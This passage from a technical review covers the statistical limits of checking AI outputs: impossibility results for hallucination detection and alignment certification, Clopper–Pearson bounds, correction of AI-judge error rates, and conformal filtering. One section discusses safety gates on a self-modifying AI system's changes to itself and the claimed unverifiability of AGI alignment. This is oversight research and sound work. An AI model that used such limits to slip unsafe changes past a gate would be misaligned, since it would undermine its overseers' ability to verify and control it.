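Both halves of the result are idealised. The negative half assumes that a detector has no labelled errors to learn from, but developers of real checkers usually have some. The positive half assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label, and the paper does not establish how many such labels a detector needs. The game's criterion is also stricter than most users' questions, because one false statement among billions is enough for a model to count as hallucinating. Karbasi and colleagues suggest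 that future work test whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold, which is much closer to measuring a residual error rate.

Even where learning is possible, requiring the learner never to miss an error can make it slow. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a learner that must find the right checker of reasoning steps among a finite number of candidates. If the learner goes with the majority of the remaining candidates, its mistakes grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, reaching about 10 for 1,024 candidates. For some sets of 1,024 candidates, a learner that must never accept a wrong step can make 1,023 mistakes, all by rejecting correct steps.

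### Soundness, generality and speed

Some checks apply to a whole AI system instead of one output. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a procedure for certifying systems as "aligned", meaning that they meet a stated objective, can have at most two of three properties. Soundness means it never certifies a misaligned system. Generality, which Agarwal calls completeness, means it certifies every aligned system and its certificates cover all possible inputs. Tractability means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

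Part of the reason no checker can catch every error is computational. For ordinary neural networks, deciding whether a network has a given property is NP-hard, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem shows that no method can decide this in every case. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so NP-hardness applies to them and Rice's theorem does not.

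The other half concerns what a checker can learn from finitely many inputs. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they behave differently only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries no input in that range gets the same outputs from both, so it must give them the same verdict, either certifying the misaligned system or rejecting the aligned one.

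A checker can have any two of the properties at once. Exact solvers are sound and general for networks of limited size, but can take exponential time. Faster methods that calculate guaranteed limits on a network's outputs are sound, but only over a restricted range of inputs. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and tried such a method on increasingly large parts of the region where the network was supposed to be safe. The method certified parts covering up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. Checking a test score against a pass mark is fast and works for any system, but is not sound.

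The second half of the argument proves less than Agarwal claims. It covers only checkers that learn about a system by querying its outputs, whereas Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself. A checker that reads θ can tell the two systems in the example apart by comparing two numbers, and a single query at 0.05 would also distinguish them. Reading the parameters of a large network is much less informative, but that is a computational difficulty, which the first half already covers.

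Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, derives a similar trilemma but draws a much stronger conclusion, that better engineering will not produce verifiably safe general AI. The paper allows that someone could certify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but it rules out a single algorithm that predicts, for every self-modifying system, whether the next modification will preserve safety. This does not rule out a particular system that adopts only changes that come with a proof. The paper treats that design as sacrificing generality, but this classification depends more on how generality is defined than on mathematics.

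### When faulty and correct outputs look the same

Even with unlimited computing power and perfect training, a checker can use only the evidence it has. If a faulty output and a correct one look exactly alike to the checker, it has to treat them alike.

*Total variation distance* measures how far apart the two groups are. For each thing x that the checker might see, let F(x) be the probability that a faulty output looks like x, and C(x) the probability that a correct output does. Add up F(x) − C(x) over every x that is more common among faulty outputs. The total is 0 if the two groups look identical, and 1 if nothing the checker sees could come from both. For any checker at all,

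detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance.

To prove this, suppose the checker flags x with probability φ(x). Its detection rate is the sum of F(x)φ(x) over all x, its false alarm rate is the sum of C(x)φ(x), and the difference is the sum of (F(x) − C(x))φ(x). Only values of x where F(x) is larger than C(x) can raise this sum, and φ(x) is at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed the distance. The proof does not depend on what is being checked. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the inequality to telling AI-generated images from real ones, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to detecting AI-written text.

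If the distance is 0.9, a checker with a false alarm rate of 5% can detect at most 95% of the faulty outputs. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, it would miss at least 50. To catch all 1,000, a checker would have to flag at least 900 of the 9,000 correct outputs, or 10%.

Even the best possible checker may do worse than the limit. Suppose that 90% of faulty outputs carry a visible sign that no correct output has, and that the other 10% look just like correct outputs. The distance is again 0.9. A checker can flag the 900 visibly faulty outputs without any false alarms, but it can only guess about the rest. If it flags 5% of them at random, it catches 5 more faults and raises 450 false alarms. It then detects 90.5% of the faulty outputs, while the limit is 95%.

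Measuring a checker sets a minimum for the distance but no maximum. The checker in the running example detects 80% of faults with 5% false alarms, so the distance must be at least 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The faults it misses might be invisible in the evidence, or a better checker might find them all.

More evidence can only help the best possible checker, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains, because that checker can always ignore the addition. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses this point to dispute claims that nobody can detect AI-written text, noting that the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples from the same source are added. This helps someone judging a model from many of its outputs, but not someone checking a single output. Rereading that output produces no new evidence, though running its code or opening a source it cites does.

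An omission can leave no trace in the text. Suppose a study measured two outcomes, and the author deletes the one that failed. If what remains reads like an honest paper about one outcome, no reader can tell the two apart from the text alone, but a reader who also has the study's original plan can. An omission shows in the text only if the reader knows what should be there, such as a required statement about excluded participants. In Litvak's test, some of the omissions that every system missed were visible in this way, so this limit does not explain why the systems missed them.

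Facts outside the record cause the same problem. If a nurse misreads a thermometer and an AI system summarises the notes faithfully, the summary is false but agrees with every document the checker has. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, distinguishes whether an answer is true from whether the given evidence supports it. A checker can test for support, but a supported answer can be false and an unsupported one can be true. In the worst case, no signal inside a model can certify that what the model asserts is true. The paper's title is broader than this result, and Karpowicz concedes that the theorems hold only under stated conditions and do not prove that every model or every query must fail.

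*HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector to spot invented details in images that software had reconstructed from measurements, and found that details consistent with the measurements were harder to detect. The detector rated a faulty image as more suspect than a clean one 91% of the time when the invented detail contradicted the measurement, but 77% of the time when it was consistent with it. Guessing would give 50%, so even invented details that fit the evidence often look unusual in some other way.

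A checker can withhold its verdict when evidence is missing. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) studies monitors that watch a system spread over several computers, where some reports may never arrive. It presents two runs that look identical to the monitor, though only one contains a violation. A monitor that must always give a definite verdict by a deadline will be wrong about one of them. Raising an alarm at every gap in the evidence does not solve this, because the alarm is false in the run without a violation.

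### A fixed risk budget for a whole lifetime

Overlap becomes a bigger problem if the total number of misses has to stay below a fixed limit for as long as the system runs. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies an AI system that keeps proposing changes to itself and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The gate's chance of accepting an unsafe change, summed over all steps, must stay within a limit. Its usefulness is its chance of accepting a safe change, also summed over all steps.

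With a budget of 1 over a million steps, the best plan is to spread it evenly, which allows a one-in-a-million chance of accepting an unsafe change at each step. If safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart (a total variation distance of about 0.38), a gate that strict accepts a safe change only about 87 times in a million. Its usefulness over the million steps is therefore about 87 accepted changes. With the same budget over 10,000 steps, it is about 33, so a hundred times as many steps give less than three times the usefulness.

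Scrivens compares this with a gate that accepts a change only if it stays within a certain distance of a version already proved safe. The distance is small enough that no change within it can be unsafe. If half of the safe changes fall within that distance, the gate accepts 500,000 safe changes and no unsafe ones in a million steps.

The second gate is also a rule that sorts changes into two groups, although Scrivens presents the contrast as a structural difference between classifying changes and verifying them. It escapes the limit because, with the evidence it uses, some region contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, so the assumption of overlap fails. A classifier with the same evidence could apply the same rule. Escaping the limit also depends on knowing how far the safe region extends. In a test on the language model GPT-2, all 50 changes tried inside the region were safe, but Scrivens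 had estimated the region's size from samples instead of proving it. The paper lists further exceptions to the limit, including short deployments and systems that restrict changes in advance so that safe and unsafe ones do not overlap.

The gate's usefulness collapses because the total risk of accepting unsafe changes is held fixed while the number of steps grows. With the same two bell curves, a gate that allows a constant 1% chance of accepting an unsafe change at each step keeps accepting about 9% of safe changes.

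### Why an average rate escapes these limits

None of these results rules out a limit on the average error rate. The theorems about computation guarantee that some programs will defeat any given checker, but those programs may be a tiny share of the work it receives. Overlap in the evidence forces a certain number of misses at a given false alarm rate, but people can estimate that number from a labelled sample. This requires correct labels for the sampled outputs, not a method that works for every possible output.

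If the people who label the sample see only what the checker saw, they will also miss the errors that this evidence doesn't show, and the measured rate of missed errors will be too low. They need more evidence, such as the original data, a longer test run or the cited source.

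## Bounding an error rate from labelled samples

People who have the evidence to recognise a fault can bound the error rate of outputs that nobody has examined. They draw outputs at random, label each one as faulty or correct, and rule out the error rates that would make that result very unlikely.

The calculation is shortest when the sample contains no faults. Suppose a share p of all outputs is faulty. A random output is then correct with probability 1−p, and n independent draws are all correct with probability (1−p)^n. If p were 1%, a clean sample of 299 would turn up slightly less than 5% of the time. A tester who sees one can therefore rule out 1% and every higher rate, by a method that goes wrong at most 5% of the time. Setting (1−p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound for any sample size:

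p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

If each label takes ten minutes, three million labels take half a million hours, or about 250 working years.

A 95% bound doesn't mean that the error rate is below it with 95% probability. That claim requires a view of how likely each rate was before the test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*.

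### Samples that contain faults

Requiring a sample with no errors can reject good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% allowed, still produces at least one error in 299 outputs about 26% of the time.

The *Clopper–Pearson bound* allows for faults. If the sample of n outputs contains k of them, the upper bound is the rate p at which a sample would contain k or fewer faults exactly 5% of the time. In symbols, p solves

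Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n outputs are faulty. With k = 0 only the first term remains, and the formula reduces to the one for a clean sample.

In the running example the checker accepts 8,750 outputs, of which 200 are faulty. A random sample of 300 accepted outputs would contain about seven of the faults. The observed rate is then 2.3% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 4.3%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 380 or so of the 8,750 are faulty. With ten times as many labels and the same share of faults, 70 in 3,000, the bound falls to 2.8%. Because this sample comes from the accepted outputs, the bound applies directly to the residual error rate. (If the checker withholds outputs below some threshold, the team must fix the threshold before drawing the sample.)

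All of this assumes that the labeller sees every fault in the sample. If the labeller detects only 70% of faults, a random output is labelled faulty with probability 0.7p. When none of 300 sampled outputs is labelled faulty, 0.7p is at most 1%, so the true rate p is at most 1.4%. The 70% has to be estimated too. If the only evidence is that the labeller found 7 of 10 planted faults, the true detection rate could be as low as 39% (again at 95% confidence), and the bound on p rises to 2.5%. Since either limit can fail 5% of the time, the combined claim holds with 90% confidence.

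### Very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI systems wrote code. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that software fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, which is more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure is too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

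Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could extrapolate from the faults they had already repaired. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding just the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

They allow an exception for a system that receives one input a month and that testers can run in a tenth of a second per input, which needs only about 16 days of testing. But checking whether each answer is right often takes far longer than producing it. This is the obstacle for most AI outputs, because people cannot label three million answers as quickly as a model can generate them.

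Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a similar argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. The immediate trigger was a set of requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Such requirements often exceed what engineers can achieve, and even more often exceed what they can demonstrate. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it is very difficult to demonstrate such low failure probabilities this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

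Bayesians reply that testers usually already have some evidence, such as a formal analysis of the code or the record of similar systems. A Bayesian assessor turns this evidence into a *prior*, a statement of how likely each error rate is before the test, and revises it using the results. Choosing a full prior is difficult, and a careless choice can make the conclusion far too optimistic. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, therefore use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the error rate is at most 0.01%". The result is the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits the statement.

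Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the rate it refers to and b for the higher rate that the assessor must rule out. After n clean outputs, the worst prior is one that puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. Bayes' rule then gives a confidence of at least

θ(1−ε)^n / (θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−b)^n)

that the error rate is no higher than b. With θ at 90%, ε at 0.01% and b at 0.1%, this reaches 95% after 830 clean outputs, compared with 2,995 without prior evidence. With θ at 50% it takes 3,270, more than the ordinary method needs (though the two kinds of 95% do not mean the same thing). To show one in a million, with θ at 90% and ε again a tenth of b, the assessor needs about 830,000 clean outputs. Prior evidence can thus save a good part of the testing, but somebody has to justify the 90%, and the number of labels still grows tenfold for each tenfold gain in reliability.

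### Correcting an AI judge's flag rate

An AI judge can check far more outputs than people can, so a team might label a few hundred by hand and give the judge the rest. The judge's flag rate is not the error rate, but a simple correction connects the two. Write d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. The judge flags a share d of the faulty outputs and a share f of the correct ones, so its flag rate is pd + (1−p)f. Solving for the base rate p gives

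base rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

In the running example, the judge flags 1,250 of 10,000 outputs, or 12.5%. The formula gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is the correct base rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges.

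The answer depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate is really 5%, the formula gives 12.3% when the team assumes 3%, and 7.5% when it assumes 7%. An error of two points in the detection rate changes the answer by only about 0.3 points. The false alarm rate matters more because it applies to the nine in ten outputs that are correct, and the problem gets worse as faults become rarer. With a true base rate of 1%, the formula gives 3.6% when the team assumes a false alarm rate of 3%, and a negative number when it assumes 7%.

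A confidence interval for the base rate must therefore include uncertainty about both the judge and the flag rate. Lee and colleagues give such an interval. For a judge that detects 70% of faults, with a 10% false alarm rate and a flag rate of 70%, the interval needs about 200 human labels, half of them on faulty outputs, to be narrower than ten percentage points. This figure already assumes unlimited AI verdicts, so adding more cannot replace the human labels.

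The judge's error rates can be the least reliable part of the estimate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used AI judges to estimate how many labels were wrong in part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult test images. After correction for the judges' errors, the estimate ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which of four other image sets the error rates came from. It was 48% when the error rates were measured against human labels.

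If a team can justify only a range for each rate, it can apply the formula across those ranges to get a range for the base rate. In the running example, a detection rate between 70% and 90% and a false alarm rate between 3% and 7% give a base rate between 6.6% and 14.2%. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's two rates in the estimation and can let them vary between kinds of output.

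### The test in "Noisy but Valid"

Feng and colleagues turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. Instead of converting the judge's flag rate into an error rate, they convert the highest tolerable error rate into a flag rate. Here is their procedure, applied to the running example with a tolerance of 15% and a 5% risk of a wrong certificate:

1. People label a small random sample, and the judge checks the same outputs. With 200 outputs, suppose that 20 are faulty and the judge flags 16 of them, along with 9 of the 180 correct ones. The estimated detection rate is 80% and the estimated false alarm rate is 5%.
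2. The tester calculates the flag rate that a model exactly at the tolerance α would produce, which is α′ = f + (d − f)α. Here it is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.15, or 16.25%.
3. The judge checks a large sample of outputs without human labels. It flags 12.5% of 10,000.
4. The tester lowers 16.25% by a safety margin and certifies the model only if the observed flag rate is below the result.

The margin is 1.645 times the square root of

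α′(1−α′)/N + α² d(1−d)/n₁ + (1−α)² f(1−f)/n₀,

where N is the number of outputs that only the judge checked, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of faulty and correct outputs in the human sample. The first term covers chance variation in the flag rate, and the other two cover the uncertainty about the judge. The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk.

| Knowledge of the judge's error rates | Threshold | Verdict at a flag rate of 12.5% |
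|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 100 human labels | 11.7% | Not certified |
| Estimated from 200 human labels | 13.0% | Certified |
| Known exactly | 15.6% | Certified |

Feng and colleagues call the difference between estimating the judge's rates and knowing them the "oracle gap". They measured it in simulations with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 AI verdicts. None of the practical methods certified as many good models as a test that used the judge's true rates. Experiments on real data, including toxic comments and a chatbot's unsafe answers, gave the same ordering.

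Using the judge can also be worse than ignoring it. For large samples, Feng and colleagues prove that their test beats human labels alone only if

(d − f)² > [α² d(1−d)/R + (1−α)² f(1−f)/(1−R)] / [R(1−R)],

where R is the model's true failure rate. In the running example the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 0.82, so the team would do better to drop the 10,000 verdicts and test with the human labels. A judge with the same detection rate but only 1% false alarms would pass, with 0.62 against 0.49.

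The paper calls its control of wrong certificates a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem includes an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. With ten faulty outputs in the human sample, the 5% figure is approximate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases.

### Prediction-powered inference and its limit

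*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same data but doesn't estimate the two error rates separately. It takes the judge's flag rate on the large sample and corrects it by the judge's average error on the human-labelled one. In the sample of 200 above, the judge flags 25 outputs but only 20 of the 200 are faulty, so its flag rate is 2.5 points too high. Subtracting that from the 12.5% flag rate gives 10%. The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, provided both samples are drawn at random from the same stream, but a bad judge makes it less precise. A refined version limits this loss by taking a weighted average of the estimate and the error rate from the human labels alone, with less weight on the judge when its verdicts are a poor guide to which outputs are faulty.

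With 200 human labels and 10,000 AI verdicts, the methods give these approximate 95% margins around the true base rate of 10%:

| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 |
| Correction formula, judge's rates estimated | ±4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | ±3.1 |
| Correction formula, judge's rates known exactly | ±0.9 |

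The correction formula does worst because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not to estimate the base rate directly. Its advantage is that the judge's error rates might carry over to a new batch of work with a different base rate. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid if those error rates stay the same, while prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels.

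Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes-or-no verdicts and random samples, no unbiased method beats the weighted version. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, the weighted version makes each human label worth at most 1/(1−ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the running example ρ² is 0.46, so 200 human labels combined with AI verdicts give an estimate no more precise than 372 human labels alone would.

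Their main theorem is that if a judge is right about the outputs no more often than the model is right about its task, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge at most halves the number of human labels needed. The running example makes this more plausible, since a judge that accepts everything there is right 90% of the time and saves no labels. A judge that flags 10% of outputs at random has the right flag rate and agrees with the truth on 82% of outputs, but it also saves none. High agreement with human labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge will reduce the need for them.

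Dorner and colleagues calculated how much an AI judge could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reduction exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. When a judge gave probabilities instead, the factor slightly exceeded two for a model five points less accurate than the judge, but not for a stronger one.

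The models are old, but the theorem does not depend on them. It assumes that checking is about as hard as doing the task. Where checking is much easier, there may be judges that make a tenth as many mistakes as the model, which could in principle save up to a factor of 20. The judge in the running example makes 6.5 mistakes for every 10 by the model. That would allow a factor of about three, but its particular mix of misses and false alarms keeps the saving below two.

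### Bounding the miss rate needs known faults

As applied here, the corrected flag rate, the test by Feng and colleagues and prediction-powered inference all put an upper bound on the base rate, the share of outputs that are faulty before any checking. A team that knows the base rate is at most 15% doesn't know how many of those faults its checker lets through. To find out, it can sample the accepted outputs, as in the sample of 300 that contained 7 faults, or measure the checker's miss rate on outputs known to be faulty.

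A random sample contains few faulty outputs. At a base rate of 10%, 100 labelled outputs include about ten faults. If the checker finds 8 of 10, the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its detection rate runs from roughly 44% to 97%. If the checker also flags 5% of correct outputs, that interval corresponds to a residual error rate between 0.3% and 6.1%. Finding 80 of 100 faults narrows the interval for the detection rate to between 71% and 87%, but requires about 1,000 labelled outputs.

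Showing with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than 1% of faults requires testing it on at least 299 known faults and having it catch them all. If 1% of outputs are faulty, people would have to label about 30,000 random outputs to find that many. Planting faults takes much less work, but the bound then applies only to faults like the planted ones.

### The "verification tax"

Some systems state a confidence with each output, and a user may want to know whether a stated 90% really means being right nine times in ten. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy is the *calibration error*. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, a paper from April 2026, proves that this gap becomes harder to measure as a model improves. With m labelled outputs and a model error rate of ε, even the best method has a worst-case error of about

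(Lε/m)^(1/3),

where L limits how steeply the gap can change as the stated confidence changes.

To measure the calibration gap to within a fixed fraction of the error rate ε, a tester needs a number of labels that grows as 1/ε². Detecting a gap as large as ε takes about 1/ε labels. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes, measuring the gap therefore takes a hundred times as many labels, and detecting it takes ten times as many. The labels needed to put an upper limit on the error rate also grow only as 1/ε, as the 3/n rule shows, so the faster growth applies to measuring calibration, not to bounding the error rate. For MMLU's 14,042 questions, Wang puts the smallest distinguishable difference at 2.2 percentage points for calibration (with L = 1 and an error rate of 15%) and 0.6 percentage points for accuracy.

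If the tester can choose which outputs to label based on their stated confidence, the best achievable error improves to about √(ε/m) and no longer depends on L. For systems that chain several components, Wang derives that the amount of testing required multiplies at every step, reaching 1,024 times the original for ten steps with L at 2. This is a worst case, because it assumes that each component amplifies the gap as much as L allows.

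Wang also proves that, without true labels, no method can guarantee an estimate of calibration error that is off by less than 0.5. A model that always states 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated if it is always right, and as badly calibrated as possible if it is always wrong. No number of answers and confidences is enough to tell these cases apart without true labels. Wang applies this result to AI judges and concludes that using one model to evaluate another without true labels cannot help. That conclusion holds only if nothing is known about the judge. The corrections above avoid the problem because they use human labels to measure how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth. Without those labels, a flag rate of 12.5% could mean that there are no faults and every flag is a false alarm, or that every item is faulty and the judge misses seven in eight.

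### What voids the bounds

A sample that isn't random can give a precise estimate for the wrong population. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by reweighting the results, but only if they knew the true proportions.

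In the code-change example, 150 of the 200 leftover faults were in 750 security changes. A sample that left out security changes would give a residual error rate of about 0.6%, when the rate for the whole stream is 2.3%. A random sample avoids this error, but setting a separate limit of 1% for security changes would require 299 clean security changes, and a random sample would need about 3,500 accepted outputs to contain that many.

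Testing consecutive outputs causes another problem, because faults often come in runs. For instance, a misunderstanding early in a task can spoil everything that follows. Salako and Zhao model this with two numbers, the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure follows another. At a failure rate of 1%, 299 independent tests have a 5% chance of all succeeding. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, 299 consecutive tests at the same failure rate have a 73% chance of all succeeding, so a clean run is hardly any evidence against that rate. In some of their scenarios, a few isolated failures even justify more confidence than no failures would, presumably because they suggest that failures don't come in long runs. Drawing outputs at random from a completed batch avoids the problem, since the draws don't follow the order of the work. The result applies to that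 batch, and extending it to future batches requires a further assumption.

Repeated attempts also invalidate the guarantee. If a team keeps drawing new samples of 299 until one is clean, a system with a 1% error rate will pass within ten attempts about 40% of the time. Trying several judges on the same human labels and keeping the one with the best result has a similar effect. Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on separate data or dividing the permitted risk among the judges, so that with five judges each test would run at 1% instead of 5%.

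When the model changes, the judge's error rates may need to be measured again, as well as the model's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well the same judge, Mistral Large, assessed two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 38 points on answers from Qwen 2.5, but by only 9 points on answers from Gemma 3, which could be due to chance. The correction formula divides by this difference, so a small error in the judge's rates has a much larger effect on the result for Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same judge error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before reusing them.

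The same caution applies to everything around the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends retesting every affected part of a system after a change to the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow. Inputs can also change gradually while the system stays the same. For calibration error, Wang divides the remaining margin by the speed of the drift to find how long a result stays valid, and the same arithmetic works for an error rate. If a sample limits the rate to 1%, the tolerance is 2%, and the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a week, the result stays valid for ten weeks. The drift rate is an assumption until someone labels new outputs to measure it.

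## What happens when only outputs that pass are accepted

A team can choose the error rate it will tolerate and let the amount of accepted work vary. It then uses labelled examples to set a score threshold and withholds every output that doesn't meet it. The other common response to a failed check is to have the model retry until an output passes. Retrying yields more accepted work, but the extra work usually contains a larger share of errors than the rest.

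### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way to choose a threshold that will work on new data with a chosen probability. In the usual "split" version, the team sets aside a calibration set that played no part in building the checker. Suppose a checker gives each output a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the team wants it to flag at least a share 1−α of faulty outputs. The team scores N outputs that it knows to be faulty and calculates

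k = ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is the k-th highest of the N scores, and the checker flags every output that scores at least that much.

With 19 faulty outputs and a target of 90%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the two lowest of the 19 scores are 0.12 and 0.31, the 18th highest is 0.31, so the checker flags every output that scores 0.31 or higher. A new faulty output from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the other 19. The checker misses it only if it ranks in the bottom two, so the chance of detection is 18/20, or 90%.

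The argument works for any score, even a useless one. With random scores, the checker would still flag 90% of faulty outputs, because it would flag about 90% of all outputs. But the calibration outputs and the new one must be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely. A threshold calibrated on last year's faults is therefore not guaranteed to catch 90% of a new model's faults.

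If k is larger than N, the checker must flag every output, so a 99% target needs at least 99 known faults. That is a third of the 299 needed to show with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than 1% of faults, but the conformal guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 99 known faults and a 99% target, the true miss rate exceeds 1% for 37% of those sets and 3% for 5%.

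### Deleting doubtful claims from an answer

A long answer can be partly right, and withholding all of it loses the correct parts. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) therefore used conformal prediction to delete individual claims, a method known as *conformal factuality*. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a doubt score based on a comparison with other answers to the same prompt. People label the claims in the calibration answers as true or false. The method deletes claims whose doubt scores reach a threshold, so removing every false claim from an answer requires a threshold no higher than the lowest score among those false claims.

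Suppose there are nine calibration answers and the target is that 80% of filtered answers contain nothing false. Then k is 8. Each answer's false claims have a lowest doubt score, and suppose these nine scores are 0.15, 0.22, 0.30 and six higher numbers. The eighth highest is 0.22, so new answers keep only claims scoring 0.22 or less. An answer whose five claims score 0.05, 0.10, 0.18, 0.40 and 0.70 loses the last two. By the same ranking argument as before, a new answer has an 80% chance of containing no false claim after filtering.

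In a chain of reasoning, deleting one step can leave a later step without support. For example, in a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the claim that p² is even depends on the claim that p² = 2q². Rubin-Toles and colleagues have GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. They keep a claim only if they also keep everything it depends on, and they calibrate the threshold on these connected groups of claims.

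### Judges that can decline to give a verdict

An AI judge can also withhold its verdict. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced this approach, called *selective evaluation*, for judges that pick the better of two texts. A cheap model judges first, and its verdict stands only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise a stronger model judges, with its own threshold. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict, and a person could take over.

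Jung and colleagues start with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999. For the labelled comparisons that pass it, they calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound on how often the judge disagrees with the majority of human annotators. They then lower the threshold step by step as long as the bound stays within the tolerance. This guarantees that, for at least 90% of the calibration sets a team might draw, the verdicts the judge gives will agree with people at the target rate or better. The guarantee is stronger than the conformal one, which only has to hold on average over those sets.

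The safety margin in the bound greatly affects how often the target is met. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the full method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 with a threshold chosen from the observed disagreement rate, without a margin, met it in 47.5%.

Models that state their own confidence tend to overstate it. Jung and colleagues instead estimated confidence by showing the judge model example verdicts from several annotators, one annotator at a time, and measuring how much its resulting verdicts agreed. On one benchmark, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.095 with this method, down from 0.217 when confidence was taken from the probability the model assigned to its verdict.

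A guarantee of this kind covers all verdicts together, so even if a fault checker is right in 90% of its verdicts, its errors may be concentrated among the outputs it accepts. A team that wants to limit the residual error rate should run the procedure on accept verdicts alone. The labels must also record whether each output is correct, since agreement with a majority of annotators is a different standard.

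### The price in withheld work

How much output remains after filtering varies greatly. The table includes two further studies of conformal factuality, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) and *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026).

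| Study | Material | Target | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Long factual answers | 80% of answers free of false claims | 18–19% of true claims |
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues | Mathematical reasoning | 90% of answers free of false claims | 80% or more of claims |
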